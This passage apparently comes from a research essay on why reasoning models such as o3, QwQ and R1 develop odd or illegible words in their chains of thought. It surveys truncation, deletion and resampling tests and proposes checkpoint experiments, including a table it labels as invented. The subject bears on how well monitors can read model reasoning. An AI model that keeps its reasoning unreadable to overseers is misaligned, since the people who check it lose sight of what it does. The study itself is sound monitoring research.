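| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
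| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |

On average, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained only with reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities that the base model already has, while distillation adds new ones. The directions of the trained vectors mattered, because replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrids worse than the base models.

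The first row of the table covers the same pair of models that Ward and colleagues studied, and there the hybrid recovered essentially nothing. The two results are compatible, because distillation may have built new mechanisms that respond to a direction already present in the base model, in which case steering the base model along that direction would achieve little. But the low recovery counts against Ward and colleagues' broader claim that reasoning models repurpose existing representations "rather than learn new capabilities from scratch". Venhoff and colleagues caution that it could also mean that their method failed to find the right vectors.

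Other experiments also show that reinforcement learning can achieve a lot with few changes. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training only steering vectors, with all other weights frozen, matched full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics tests. With a 4,096-number vector in each of 32 layers, for example, training would adjust about 131,000 numbers in a model with billions.

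Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning circuits. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* that the vector in the last layer acted mainly on the first token of the response, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. A better opening can improve an answer by leading the model into a familiar way of solving problems, which would still be reuse because that method already worked.

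### Looking for parts that began without a function

Attention heads that become active only during later training might seem better candidates for co-option. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared the circuits that models used on mathematics problems before and after training. Distillation kept about two-thirds of the base model's heads in the circuit and added many others. Supervised fine-tuning also added many heads, most of which stayed. Under GRPO, a small number of heads joined and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell.

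Switching off the added heads had mixed effects. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 26.6% to 16.6%. In a 7-billion-weight model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so these are changes of three and four problems.

A head that joins a mathematics circuit existed from the start of training and may already have been used for other kinds of text. Park and colleagues compared the circuits only on reasoning problems, so their results fit either reuse or co-option.

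Parts of a network can keep traces of a lost ability for a long time. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then abruptly switched them to another. After a switch from German to French, the models' ability to recognise German fell almost to the level they reached with scrambled audio. Yet when models were trained on their first language again, they learned it 14% faster than models that had never encountered it. Replacing the earliest layers with those of a model without this history removed a significant part of the advantage.

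These traces regained a function they once had, so they differ from a co-opted by-product, which gains a function for the first time. They may also have stayed in use, because the early layers processed the sounds of the second language too. The experiment still shows that a test of current ability can miss a structure that will speed up later learning.

Following a model through training can also reveal structures that nobody was looking for. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, did this with a model of only 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. They made small random changes to the weights of one head at a time and calculated a number called a susceptibility for each token in its context:

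χ = −Cov(change in overall error, error on this token − overall error)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. A negative χ suggests the head helps predict the token. Each token in context had 16 χ values, one per head, and the researchers drew a map on which tokens with similar values lay close together.

Early in training, spaces and line breaks were scattered along the map. Their susceptibilities began to fall after about 1,000 steps, and by step 9,000 some had formed a separate cluster. By the end of training, at step 49,900, this cluster had rejoined the main body as a protrusion that the researchers call the "spacing fin". The fin contained spaces that followed other spaces, and those further out generally had more spaces before them. Models trained from three other random starting points produced broadly similar maps.

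Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had developed a way to count spaces, but they do not fully explain how it works. They did not test whether removing the structure made predictions worse, or show that any later computation used a count. Their tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, produced many separate spaces, which may have made the structure unusually prominent.

The fin was unexpected, but it has not been shown to be a by-product. Spaces are very common in computer code, where their number often follows a pattern, so counting them could have been useful from the start. The falling susceptibilities also suggest that the heads were getting better at predicting spaces while the cluster formed. As with attention sinks, arguing for co-option would require a checkpoint at which the structure existed but did not yet help.

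In a follow-up, *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M and found 510 interpretable clusters, which remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. This suggests such maps can reveal structure in larger networks. But the clusters came from a finished model, so they do not show which structures formed before they had a use.

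## Whether reasoning models depend on their illegible text

OpenAI has not released o3's weights, which researchers would need to study its circuits, or most of its reasoning. Researchers who want to know whether a model needs its illegible text have therefore mostly worked with open models. They remove the illegible text from a chain of thought and check whether the answers get worse.

### Jose's study

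The best-known test is in Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Jose made science questions from GPQA-Diamond harder by removing the multiple-choice options, then gave them to 14 models. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3-235B, and six versions of Claude. The others were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1.

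Jose split each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score them, giving higher scores to less legible text. In one example, R1 works out how many products a bromobenzene reaction can have. A chunk that scored 1 reads like a student thinking aloud. In a chunk that scored 5, the name "Sibelius" interrupts an otherwise sensible sentence. In one that scored 8, R1 reaches its answer of 2 amid fragments such as "Olso, Mom likes y'all".

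Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text in its reasoning but then answered legibly. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause. The beginning of a chain of thought was usually easy to read, but later parts were much more likely to be illegible. Harder questions also led to more illegible text, even after Jose allowed for their longer reasoning.

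To test whether the illegible text was useful, Jose cut QwQ's reasoning where chunks began to score 6 or more, then had another copy of QwQ answer immediately from what was left. Wrong answers increased by 36%, while the paper's abstract reports a 53% fall in accuracy. These figures are compatible if both are relative changes. For example, if accuracy fell from about 40% to 19%, that would be a 53% fall, and wrong answers would rise by about 36%, ignoring answers that were partly correct.

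Jose concluded that the illegible text was useful to the model, but a further test suggested that it was no better than legible text. Jose sampled 100 responses from QwQ to each question and measured how legibility correlated with correctness. Legible responses did better on some questions and worse on others, and the average correlation was only 0.061.

This is evidence against a superior private language, but it is little evidence about whether QwQ depends on the text. Suppose QwQ produces odd text when it is stuck, and the text helps it recover. The odd text would then appear mostly on problems QwQ is more likely to get wrong, but would help it get some of them right. These effects could offset each other, leaving the correlation between odd text and correct answers close to zero even if the text helped.

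### What truncation removes

A commenter on Jose's post used an invented example to explain the main problem with the truncation test. A model has to add 43, 29, 86 and 12. It writes that 43 + 29 is 72, followed by "marinade marinade". It then adds 86 to get 158, writes more nonsense, and adds 12 to get 170. If we cut the text at the first "marinade", the model has to do the last two additions without writing anything down, so it may well get the answer wrong even if "marinade" contributed nothing.

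Jose agreed that something like this was happening, but doubted that anyone could reliably separate the useful words from the useless ones. One garbled passage contained the phrase "three product calculation", and the answer was three. When Jose asked a Claude model to explain the passage, it only reported being confused. Jose also repeated the test with 500-character chunks, in case the larger ones had included too much readable text, and got similar results. Smaller chunks make the position of the cut more precise, but the test still removes all the text after the cut.

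Truncation can also remove the model's stated answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) inserted errors into worked solutions that a model then read. When the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, errors in the last third reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only that line from the original solutions, similar errors reduced accuracy by 4 points, so the original test had mostly measured whether the model could copy the answer.

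This effect was much weaker in the largest model Garcia tested, which had 32 billion weights. QwQ is the same size, so a missing answer line may not explain much of its drop, but the loss of later working still could.

Garcia also recommends measuring how often a model answers correctly when given only the question. A model that can answer without reasoning will appear not to need any part of its chain of thought.

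### Deletion, replacement and resampling

Other tests leave the later reasoning in place or let the model write it again, but they have problems of their own.

| Test | What the researcher does | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes only the odd words | The text becomes shorter and unlike anything the model would write |
| Truncation | Removes everything from the first odd passage onwards | Later working and the stated answer disappear too |
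| Replacement | Puts neutral tokens or a paraphrase in place of the odd words | Neutral tokens may do the same job as filler; a paraphrase may add or lose meaning |
| Resampling | Cuts before the odd passage and lets the model continue many times | The model may write similar text again; keeping only the clean continuations may select easier attempts |

Unfamiliar text does not always do much harm. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that removing every letter from a mathematical chain of thought lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, while masking the letters instead raised it by 4.7 points. With all the natural language removed and the lines shuffled, accuracy was still 83%. But the numbers and symbols remained, so the model may have been able to find the answer among them. On a chemistry question, much more of the reasoning may be in the words.

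Deleting text also removes positions where the network could compute, and filler at such positions raised accuracy by up to 13 points in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) studies models that make decisions for embodied agents, and avoids this problem by replacing their reasoning with padding of equal length, so that the test is aimed at what the text says.

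Using both tests on o3's odd words would be more informative than using either alone. If deleting the words lowered accuracy but replacing them with an equal length of dots did not, the words would probably be acting as filler. If the dots also lowered accuracy, the particular words might matter, or the model might do worse only because it had never reasoned with dots.

A model may also use text whose removal doesn't change its answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes experiments that removed, replaced or paraphrased one reasoning step and left the rest intact. The model could often recover the answer from other steps, even when the missing one was important. An odd word could likewise contribute something that the model repeats elsewhere.

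Resampling avoids unfamiliar text because the model writes the continuation itself. But when Jose let QwQ continue from the cut, it very often wrote at least as much reasoning as Jose had removed. It could replace whatever was missing, so its final accuracy would not show whether the removed passage had helped.

A commenter instead gave QwQ one of its complete reasoning chains, sampled several answers and compared their accuracy with the model's usual accuracy on that question. Less legible chains led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length. Longer chains may contain more useful work as well as more illegible text.

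Caleb Biddulph, who proposed vestigial reasoning, suggested a way to deal with the model's unfamiliarity with edited chains of thought. Researchers would remove the illegible tokens from a model's chains, or replace them with dots, and then fine-tune the model on the edited chains and the original answers. If the tokens had carried no useful information, the model should get used to their absence and perform about as well as before.

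Another commenter was 90% confident that such an experiment would lower the performance of Jose's models by at most 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for reasoning as illegible as o3's, but had not found time to run the experiment. A small drop would show that a model could learn to do without the illegible tokens, but the original model might still have depended on them, because fine-tuning can teach it another way to reach the answer.

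### Did training produce the illegible text?

Critics also questioned whether some of Jose's illegible text came from training at all. Jose accessed R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting open models. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 extensively and usually found its reasoning fluent, even on long GPQA problems. But on badly configured servers, R1 produced what nostalgebraist called "token soup", a mixture of words and characters that looked almost random. The problem could affect R1's answers as well as its reasoning. Jose's R1 samples looked more like token soup than like o3's repeated use of a few favourite words.

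Jose first replied that the hosts returning legible text seemed to be the ones running R1 with less precise weights. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) then reran Jose's code on another host, which apparently stored the weights at the same 8-bit precision as Jose's host.

| Host | Average illegibility score | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's run) | 4.31 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
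| Novita (rerun) | 2.28 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

No response from Novita scored above 5 for illegibility. On the questions where Jose's samples had averaged 7 or more, R1 was wrong 78% of the time on Targon and 48% of the time on Novita. Since R1 was both easier to read and more accurate on Novita, a fault at Targon probably garbled the text. If so, the gibberish came from the server and is not evidence of what happens to useless patterns during training.

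Jose replied that the evidence was "pretty convincing" and accepted that it undermined some of the paper's claims. But he noted that illegible reasoning could help a model reach an answer even if legible reasoning would have helped more. nostalgebraist agreed with this distinction and had not tested whether R1 would have done as well if it had stopped when the gibberish began. In that case, a model would depend on its illegible text without benefiting from it.

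The QwQ results replicated better than the R1 results. In *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, lbernick (2026) again found similarly high illegibility scores for QwQ's reasoning, but this rerun too failed to reproduce R1's gibberish. It also used Novita, so it adds little evidence about other hosts. Jose thought the QwQ results were less sensitive to the choice of host, but was not confident.

A high illegibility score does not always mean that the text is gibberish. GPT-4o gave consistent scores when it graded the same text twice, but other grader models disagreed with it. QwQ often switches to Chinese. When lbernick had GPT-4o-mini translate a sample of the non-English passages, GPT-4o-mini judged nearly all of them coherent. Yet GPT-4o was much more likely to give a high illegibility score to chains with at least 100 Chinese characters. Chains with many expressions of doubt, such as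 "wait" and "hmm", also tended to score higher.

This weakens the truncation test further. Some of what Jose removed from QwQ may have been readable reasoning in Chinese, or an ordinary attempt to correct a mistake. Losing either could lower accuracy even if the nonsense words had no function.

1a3orn also read hundreds of reasoning chains from open models such as DeepSeek's, Ling and MiniMax, looking for illegible text, and found no gibberish like Jose's that seemed natural. Bronson Schoen replied that R1's legibility is little evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek had found R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read and gave R1 supervised training partly to fix this. Neither nostalgebraist nor lbernick reran R1-Zero, so its illegibility remains unexplained. Schoen also objected to attributing each case of strange reasoning to a separate technical fault, because people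 can always propose one after seeing the text.

### How o3 treats its own words

The dispute about hosting does not affect o3, whose transcripts came from OpenAI. Schoen thinks the exact repetitions in them almost certainly have no function, but that some other uses of the odd words do. For example, o3 often seems to use "Myself" for the voice that writes the reasoning and "ChatGPT" for the assistant that answers the user. Schoen expects that removing "Myself" or "Redwood" from such passages would damage the reasoning.

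nostalgebraist was less sure that "Myself" had a consistent meaning, but agreed that removing all the odd words would probably disrupt the model. Their remaining disagreement is largely about whether such language develops by default, as Schoen believes, or results from a poorly constrained training process. The published transcripts cannot settle whether o3 needs the words, because nobody has reported removing them and letting the model continue.

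Outsiders can, however, put o3's words into a prompt. In the informal test where o3 ignored its own vocabulary, the user asked for a sudoku puzzle and scattered words such as "disclaim" and "marinade" through the request. The comparison prompt included words such as "glitch", "quantum" and "buffer", and o3 commented on them. The user suggested that o3's odd words might act as padding that shifts the network's internal activity in a simple direction without carrying meaning.

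The same user then noticed that "marinade" appeared 114 times in one set of o3's transcripts, and that 100 of those were in the exact phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". This fits poorly with the idea that the words are interchangeable padding, because they would then probably appear in more varied combinations.

Another commenter reran the comparison prompt and got a weaker reaction from o3, only a remark about using fewer digits for "a more glitchy feel". The difference may have come from the words' ordinary meanings, since a puzzle can easily have a glitch theme but "disclaim" does not suggest a theme. When the commenter used words related to o3's vocabulary, such as "renounce" and "sauce", o3 briefly discussed whether to renounce references. The commenter could see only summaries of o3's reasoning, which might have left out other reactions.

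Even a reliable version of this test might not show how o3 uses the words in its own reasoning. OpenAI's format marks the user's text and the model's reasoning as separate channels, so the model can learn to treat the same word differently in each. Pretraining also includes web pages full of stray text, which may teach models to ignore nonsense in a prompt. And when o3 writes "marinade" itself, the word follows whatever internal state made it likely, which is absent when the word comes from a user's prompt.

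nostalgebraist found some evidence that avoids part of this problem. Asked to think about a string of its odd words until it understood them, o3 counted letters, tried ciphers and looked for synonyms. It then fell into a loop, writing the same 14-word phrase 14 times as part of its own reasoning, without noticing any connection to the phrase it was analysing. This suggests that o3 cannot explain its vocabulary in either channel. But a network can use a pattern without being able to describe it, so the loop is better evidence about o3's self-knowledge than about the words' function.

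### Later models

Models released after o3 have shown other kinds of unusual reasoning. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research measured how much of the coding model's reasoning was in non-Latin scripts.

| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% |
| GPT-5.2, a test version | 0.012% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% |

Only about one token in 180 of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning was in a foreign language, but that was about 34 times the rate for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and they were more common when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops. A multilingual reader may be able to follow this mixing, and the figures do not show whether the model depends on it. Replacing each foreign word with its English equivalent would test this fairly cleanly, because the meaning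 would stay roughly the same.

Terse reasoning is another possible sign of a new language. DeepSeek penalised length when training its V3.2 model, whose reasoning drops verbs and spaces as it goes on. But 1a3orn found that the shorthand was often no more efficient than full words. V3.2 abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one, and a passage of 92 tokens took only 89 when 1a3orn wrote the words out in full. A Chinese phrase in another reasoning chain contained a typing mistake that people make because two characters sound the same. 1a3orn concluded that the model was imitating hurried human notes.

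Text can also be hard to use when it has no strange words and every word keeps its usual meaning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* gave weaker models unfinished reasoning from 12 models and measured how well those weaker models could complete the task. Reasoning from the best-performing and most efficient models helped least, possibly because strong models leave out steps that a weaker model needs.

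### Training models to write gibberish

Researchers can also produce gibberish deliberately in small open models, which avoids relying on OpenAI's transcripts. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (Julian H, RohanS and colleagues, January 2026) describes several attempts using models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The most successful method raised the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common, and added a small reward for varied output.

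In several runs, the model then wrote more and more nonsense while its accuracy on GSM8K stayed the same or improved. In one example, a model works out how many weeks someone must babysit to afford a phone. Fragments of computer code and characters from several languages interrupt the solution, but every step of the arithmetic is readable. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to ignore the gibberish.

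Some of the same tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in runs with different random seeds. Random drift alone would not explain this overlap, so something about the starting model or the training setup probably made these tokens easier to adopt, even though they did not appear to help.

Two other kinds of pressure also failed to produce a useful private language. When Julian H and colleagues rewarded a model for moving away from its original distribution, it often solved the problem in plain English and then added a long string of junk. When they rewarded another model for using about 50 tokens, it eventually hit the target exactly but mostly stopped doing useful reasoning.

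A commenter described a different experiment in which a length target did produce strange language. The commenter trained a small Qwen model to forecast events, and its reasoning became shorter, apparently because the task was too hard for more reasoning to help. A penalty for straying too far from a target length of 1,000 tokens made the wording odd, and a target of 1,600 made it complete nonsense. The model may have been filling space. This evidence is anecdotal, as the commenter had deleted the logs.

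In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, the researchers judged from reading the transcripts that the gibberish was useless. They did not test this by deleting the gibberish and measuring accuracy, because the edited text would have been unfamiliar to the model. They suggest training the original model on two sets of outputs, one with the gibberish and one without, and comparing the results.

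Another commenter predicted that longer training would change the outcome. Once gibberish is present, a model that sometimes uses it should earn more reward than one that never does. Depending on how long a model had trained, experiments might therefore find that it ignores its gibberish, uses it but could replace it with plain text, or cannot do without it. This is essentially the phase hypothesis applied to small models, but the published runs stopped while the models still appeared to ignore their gibberish.

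## How to show that a pattern became useful during training

Researchers cannot tell from the finished model alone whether longer training turned useless gibberish into something the model needs. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, makes the general argument in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. The title is Saphra's name for explaining a trained network only from its final state. The essay uses the example of cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, Europeans thought that a bird raising a cuckoo chick was honouring a holy guest. They could recognise that the bird was being tricked only by considering how the cuckoo's role evolved.

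Saphra points out that a conspicuous structure in a finished network may be a vestige, or a side effect of training that never did anything. Removing the structure may not reveal this, because removal puts the network in an unfamiliar situation, and it may fail for that reason alone. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) adds that a vestigial behaviour can stay entangled with the rest of the network, with one part producing information that another part cancels. Removing the first part leaves the second with nothing to cancel, so performance falls even though the behaviour was no longer useful.

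Saphra nearly made this kind of mistake. When Saphra and several co-authors trained text classifiers with different random seeds, the models fell into clusters that handled new data differently. Each run seemed trapped in its cluster, but one cluster might have been an earlier stage that slower runs had yet to leave. Checkpoints showed that models at the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, while some others moved to the better cluster.

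Saphra advises repeating any analysis on several checkpoints. Observation alone is not enough for causal claims, so testing the phase hypothesis requires intervening at several points in training.

### The order of events

The phase hypothesis predicts that an odd word first becomes common while removing it changes nothing. Later, removing it lowers accuracy. Later still, accuracy also falls when equally long filler takes the word's place, because the model has come to use that word in particular. Testing this takes three measurements at each checkpoint t:

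F(t) = share of responses that contain the word

R(t) = accuracy with the text intact − accuracy with the word removed

S(t) = accuracy with the text intact − accuracy with the word replaced by filler

Researchers should calculate R and S only on responses that contain the word. Otherwise, a word that has only become more frequent could seem to have become more useful. Suppose removing the word always lowers the score on those responses by 4 percentage points. If the word spreads from 1% of responses to 70%, the drop over the whole test would grow from 0.04 points to 2.8.

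Other histories would produce a different order.

| History of the word | Removal effect R as training continues |
|---|---|
| Useful from the start | Positive as soon as the word appears |
| By-product that the model later uses | Near zero while the word spreads, then positive |
| Vestige | Positive early, near zero later |
| Never used | Near zero throughout |

Researchers can tell these histories apart only if the checkpoints are close enough together. If a word is absent at one checkpoint and both common and useful at the next, it may have been useful from the start, or it may have appeared first and become useful later.

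Comparing R with S shows whether the model needs the word itself or just some token in its place. In one experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, a model answered two questions in a row, and a monitor penalised it for working on the second question while reasoning about the first. Deleting the first stretch of reasoning lowered accuracy on the second question from 96.5% to 94.4%. Replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy completely, so the model needed a token in that position but not a particular one.

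Every removal method has side effects, as the tests on illegible reasoning showed, so researchers need to use the same method at every checkpoint and check it against a control. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a useful control. The main test erases a direction from a model's internal activity and measures the change in behaviour. The control repeats this procedure on a model in which the direction had failed an earlier validation check. If behaviour changed there too, the procedure would probably be disturbing models in some general way. For an odd word, the equivalent control would be to remove an ordinary word that is equally common and carries little meaning.

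Both the model and the text it writes change between checkpoints, which makes a removal test harder to interpret. When Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," into partial solutions, they took some from the base model and some from a late checkpoint, and had both models continue both kinds. A removal test could use the same design. If removing "marinade" lowers the late model's performance on both kinds of text but never lowers the early model's, training has changed how the model processes the word. If removing it lowers both models' performance, but only on late text, the change is in how the word is used in the text.

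Even a pattern's frequency depends on how researchers sample from the model. At a temperature of 1.0, the final checkpoint of the RL-Zero run wrote "wait" 12.4 times per 1,000 tokens. At 0.6, which favours probable tokens more strongly, it wrote the word 76.5 times per 1,000, while the base model's rate hardly changed. Researchers therefore have to use the same sampling settings for every checkpoint they compare.

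### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. They describe a reasoning model that starts using the word "marinade" during reinforcement learning. The accuracies cover only responses that contain the word.

| Training step | Responses with the word | Accuracy, text intact | Word removed | Replaced by dots | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 41% | 41% | 41% | 0 | 0 |
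| 600 | 35% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 57% | 53% | 57% | 4 | 0 |
| 1,400 | 70% | 64% | 56% | 59% | 8 | 5 |

At step 600, the word is common, but removing it has no effect. By step 1,000, removing it lowers performance by 4 points, and replacing it with dots recovers all 4, so the model seems to need only the extra positions. By step 1,400, removing the word lowers performance by 8 points, and dots recover only 3. The other 5 seem to depend on the word itself, unless the dots are disturbing the model.

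The intact accuracy rises by 14 points after step 600, but this doesn't show that the word helped, because the model was also learning mathematics during this time. To measure the word's effect, the researchers train the model again from the same starting point, with the same problems and number of steps, but prevent it from ever writing "marinade".

Suppose the original model finishes with 66% on the full test. If the blocked model reaches only 61%, the word improved the original model. If the blocked model also reaches 66%, the original depends on the word without benefiting from it. If the blocked model reaches 69%, the original would have done better without the habit, even though removing the word now lowers its score.

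### Dependence without benefit

In constructive neutral evolution, an organism comes to depend on a spare part that never made it fitter. The middle outcome could arise in a similar way. Suppose the model habitually writes "marinade" after a subtotal. An attention head that later uses the subtotal can read it from the number itself or from the position of "marinade", which also carries it. Both routes work, so reward doesn't select between them. Over many updates, the head may drift towards the second route while weight decay weakens the first. Removing "marinade" would then make the sum wrong. Replacing it with dots might do the same, because the head's queries match the key that "marinade" produces. The model would have gone through every stage in the invented table without the word ever improving an answer.

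The analogy is loose because random drift and weight decay would have to take the place of mutation in biology. Nobody has observed this happening to an odd word. But a small model came to depend heavily on the start token while gaining almost nothing from it, which shows that the outcome is possible.

### Blocking a pattern from the start

Chen and Shwartz-Ziv's team ran a control of this kind on BERT, an older Google model that learns by filling in missing words. During training, some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on grammatical relations, such as the link between a noun and its adjective. The team suppressed this pattern by adding a penalty to the loss whenever grammatically related words attended strongly to each other. In other runs, they rewarded the pattern or suppressed it for only the first 3,000 steps. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The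 grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the grammatical sentence.

| Grammatical attention | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

Grammar scores fell when the pattern was suppressed throughout training, which is evidence that the pattern helps and not just that the trained model depends on it. The loss is harder to interpret because encouraging the pattern raised it even more than suppressing the pattern did, so interfering with attention apparently raises the loss in itself. In ordinary runs, models with stronger grammatical attention did not tend to be better at grammar, so comparing those runs would have missed the benefit.

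Grammatical attention appeared shortly before grammar scores rose, but this is still not a case of co-option, because a pattern that forms before one ability improves can already be helping with something else. The loss was already falling steeply as the pattern formed, so the pattern was probably useful at once.

Researchers could adapt the brief suppression to test the phase hypothesis more directly, by blocking an odd word only while it appears useless. If the model later adopted the word and performed just as well, the useless stage would have been unnecessary. If only models that went through that stage gained the benefit, the by-product would have supplied something that later training needed. The timing of the block's end matters. In BERT, the pattern didn't form properly after long suppression, and the worst models came from lifting the suppression during an abrupt transition in learning.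 The small gain from brief suppression was also no longer statistically significant after longer training.

The simplest way to block a word is to set its probability to zero whenever the model writes. The training software has to apply the same rule, as with the min-p filter. But a model can use another word in the same role. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which learned from written reasoning, hardly uses "wait" but opens sentences with "but" about 98 times per 1,000 tokens and with "perhaps" about 28 times. If blocking "wait" made no difference to such a model, this would show only that it did not need that particular word. To test whether it needed any such marker, researchers would have to block all of them together.

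### Moving a pattern into another run

The reverse of blocking is to give a pattern to a model that lacks it. Kou and colleagues did this in their experiment where reinforcement learning erased "wait". With the longer response limit, the model that had learned to write "Wait," reached 68.2% after reinforcement learning, while a matched model that had learned "Next," instead reached 66.6%. At the end, the second model did not write "wait" once in 8.2 million tokens, so it did not need the word to improve.

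The gap of 1.6 points is too small to interpret without knowing how much results vary between repeated runs. The first model also stopped using "wait", so the comparison tests whether starting with the word gives a lasting advantage, not whether continuing to use it would help.

A transplant experiment could test the phase hypothesis by taking a word from a run in which removing it had begun to hurt performance, then training an early checkpoint of another run to produce it. If the word helped immediately, its usefulness would come from the text itself. If it helped only after further training, that model would have had to learn how to use it. The word might also never help, as when Qwen3-235B copied Claude's filler but didn't get the same benefit from it.

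### How many answers and how many runs

Small effects require large tests. To compare accuracy with and without a word, the number of answers needed in each arm (each version of the text) is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If removing the word lowers accuracy from 50% to 48%, then

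n = 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004 ≈ 9,800

That is 9,800 answers per arm at a single checkpoint. Testing both arms on the same problems can greatly reduce the number, because problems that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, add no noise to the comparison. If d is the share of problems on which exactly one version of the text leads to a right answer, the number of problems needed is about

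n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose removing the pattern turns 6% of the answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Then d, the share of answers that change between right and wrong, is 0.10, and about 1,950 problems are enough to detect the drop of 2 percentage points in accuracy. If the results with and without the pattern were unrelated on each problem, d would be about 0.50 and pairing would not reduce the number of problems needed.

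Answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, so ten answers to each of 1,000 problems are not 10,000 independent results. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* therefore draws whole questions at random, with all five of their episodes, and recalculates the result 2,000 times to see how much it varies. Kou and colleagues resample problems in the same way and use the same selection at every checkpoint.

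The phase hypothesis is even harder to test, because it is about a change in the effect. Showing that R grew by 2 points between two checkpoints takes about twice as many answers per arm as showing that it is 2 points at one checkpoint, because both estimates of R contain noise. It also requires evidence that R was close to zero at the earlier checkpoint. Finding no significant effect in a small test is not enough, because such a test could easily miss a real one. Researchers should decide in advance which effects are too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. Kou and colleagues used a similar rule for their prediction that the sensitivity d′ would not rise. They would have accepted the prediction only if the upper end of a 90% interval for the change was below 0.25.

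Testing many tokens also raises the risk of finding effects that are due to chance. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) describes a search through 200 candidate tokens. The researchers banned each token in turn and looked for a fall in accuracy of at least 1 point. On a test of 500 problems, 1 point is five answers. Reliably detecting a difference that small when accuracy is near 50% takes about 39,000 unpaired answers in each condition. If researchers tested 200 useless tokens at the 5% significance level, they should expect about ten apparent effects by chance. Any token found this way needs a second test on new problems.

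More answers do not help with differences between training runs. The blocked run may end up better or worse than the original because of its random seed. In the experiments of Sullivan and Koller, the accuracy of Llama after RLVR had a standard deviation of about 4 points across five seeds, while Qwen's was about 1 point. If σ is the standard deviation across runs and δ is the benefit to detect, each arm needs about

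number of runs = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

Detecting a benefit of 2 points would take about 63 runs per arm at Llama's level of variation and 4 at Qwen's. A few more than 4 would be better, because σ is uncertain with so few runs. Even 63 runs per arm is feasible for a model with a billion weights, but not for one like o3.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) identifies a related problem for agents trained by reinforcement learning to meet a formal specification. Weakening or removing a clause, retraining and comparing the agents may not show whether the clause influenced training, because the same behaviour can satisfy both versions of the specification perfectly. The two agents may then behave differently only because each settled on a different perfect solution. Similarly, a blocked run may reason differently from the original for reasons unrelated to the blocked word, so both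 arms need several seeds.

### Functions that an average can hide

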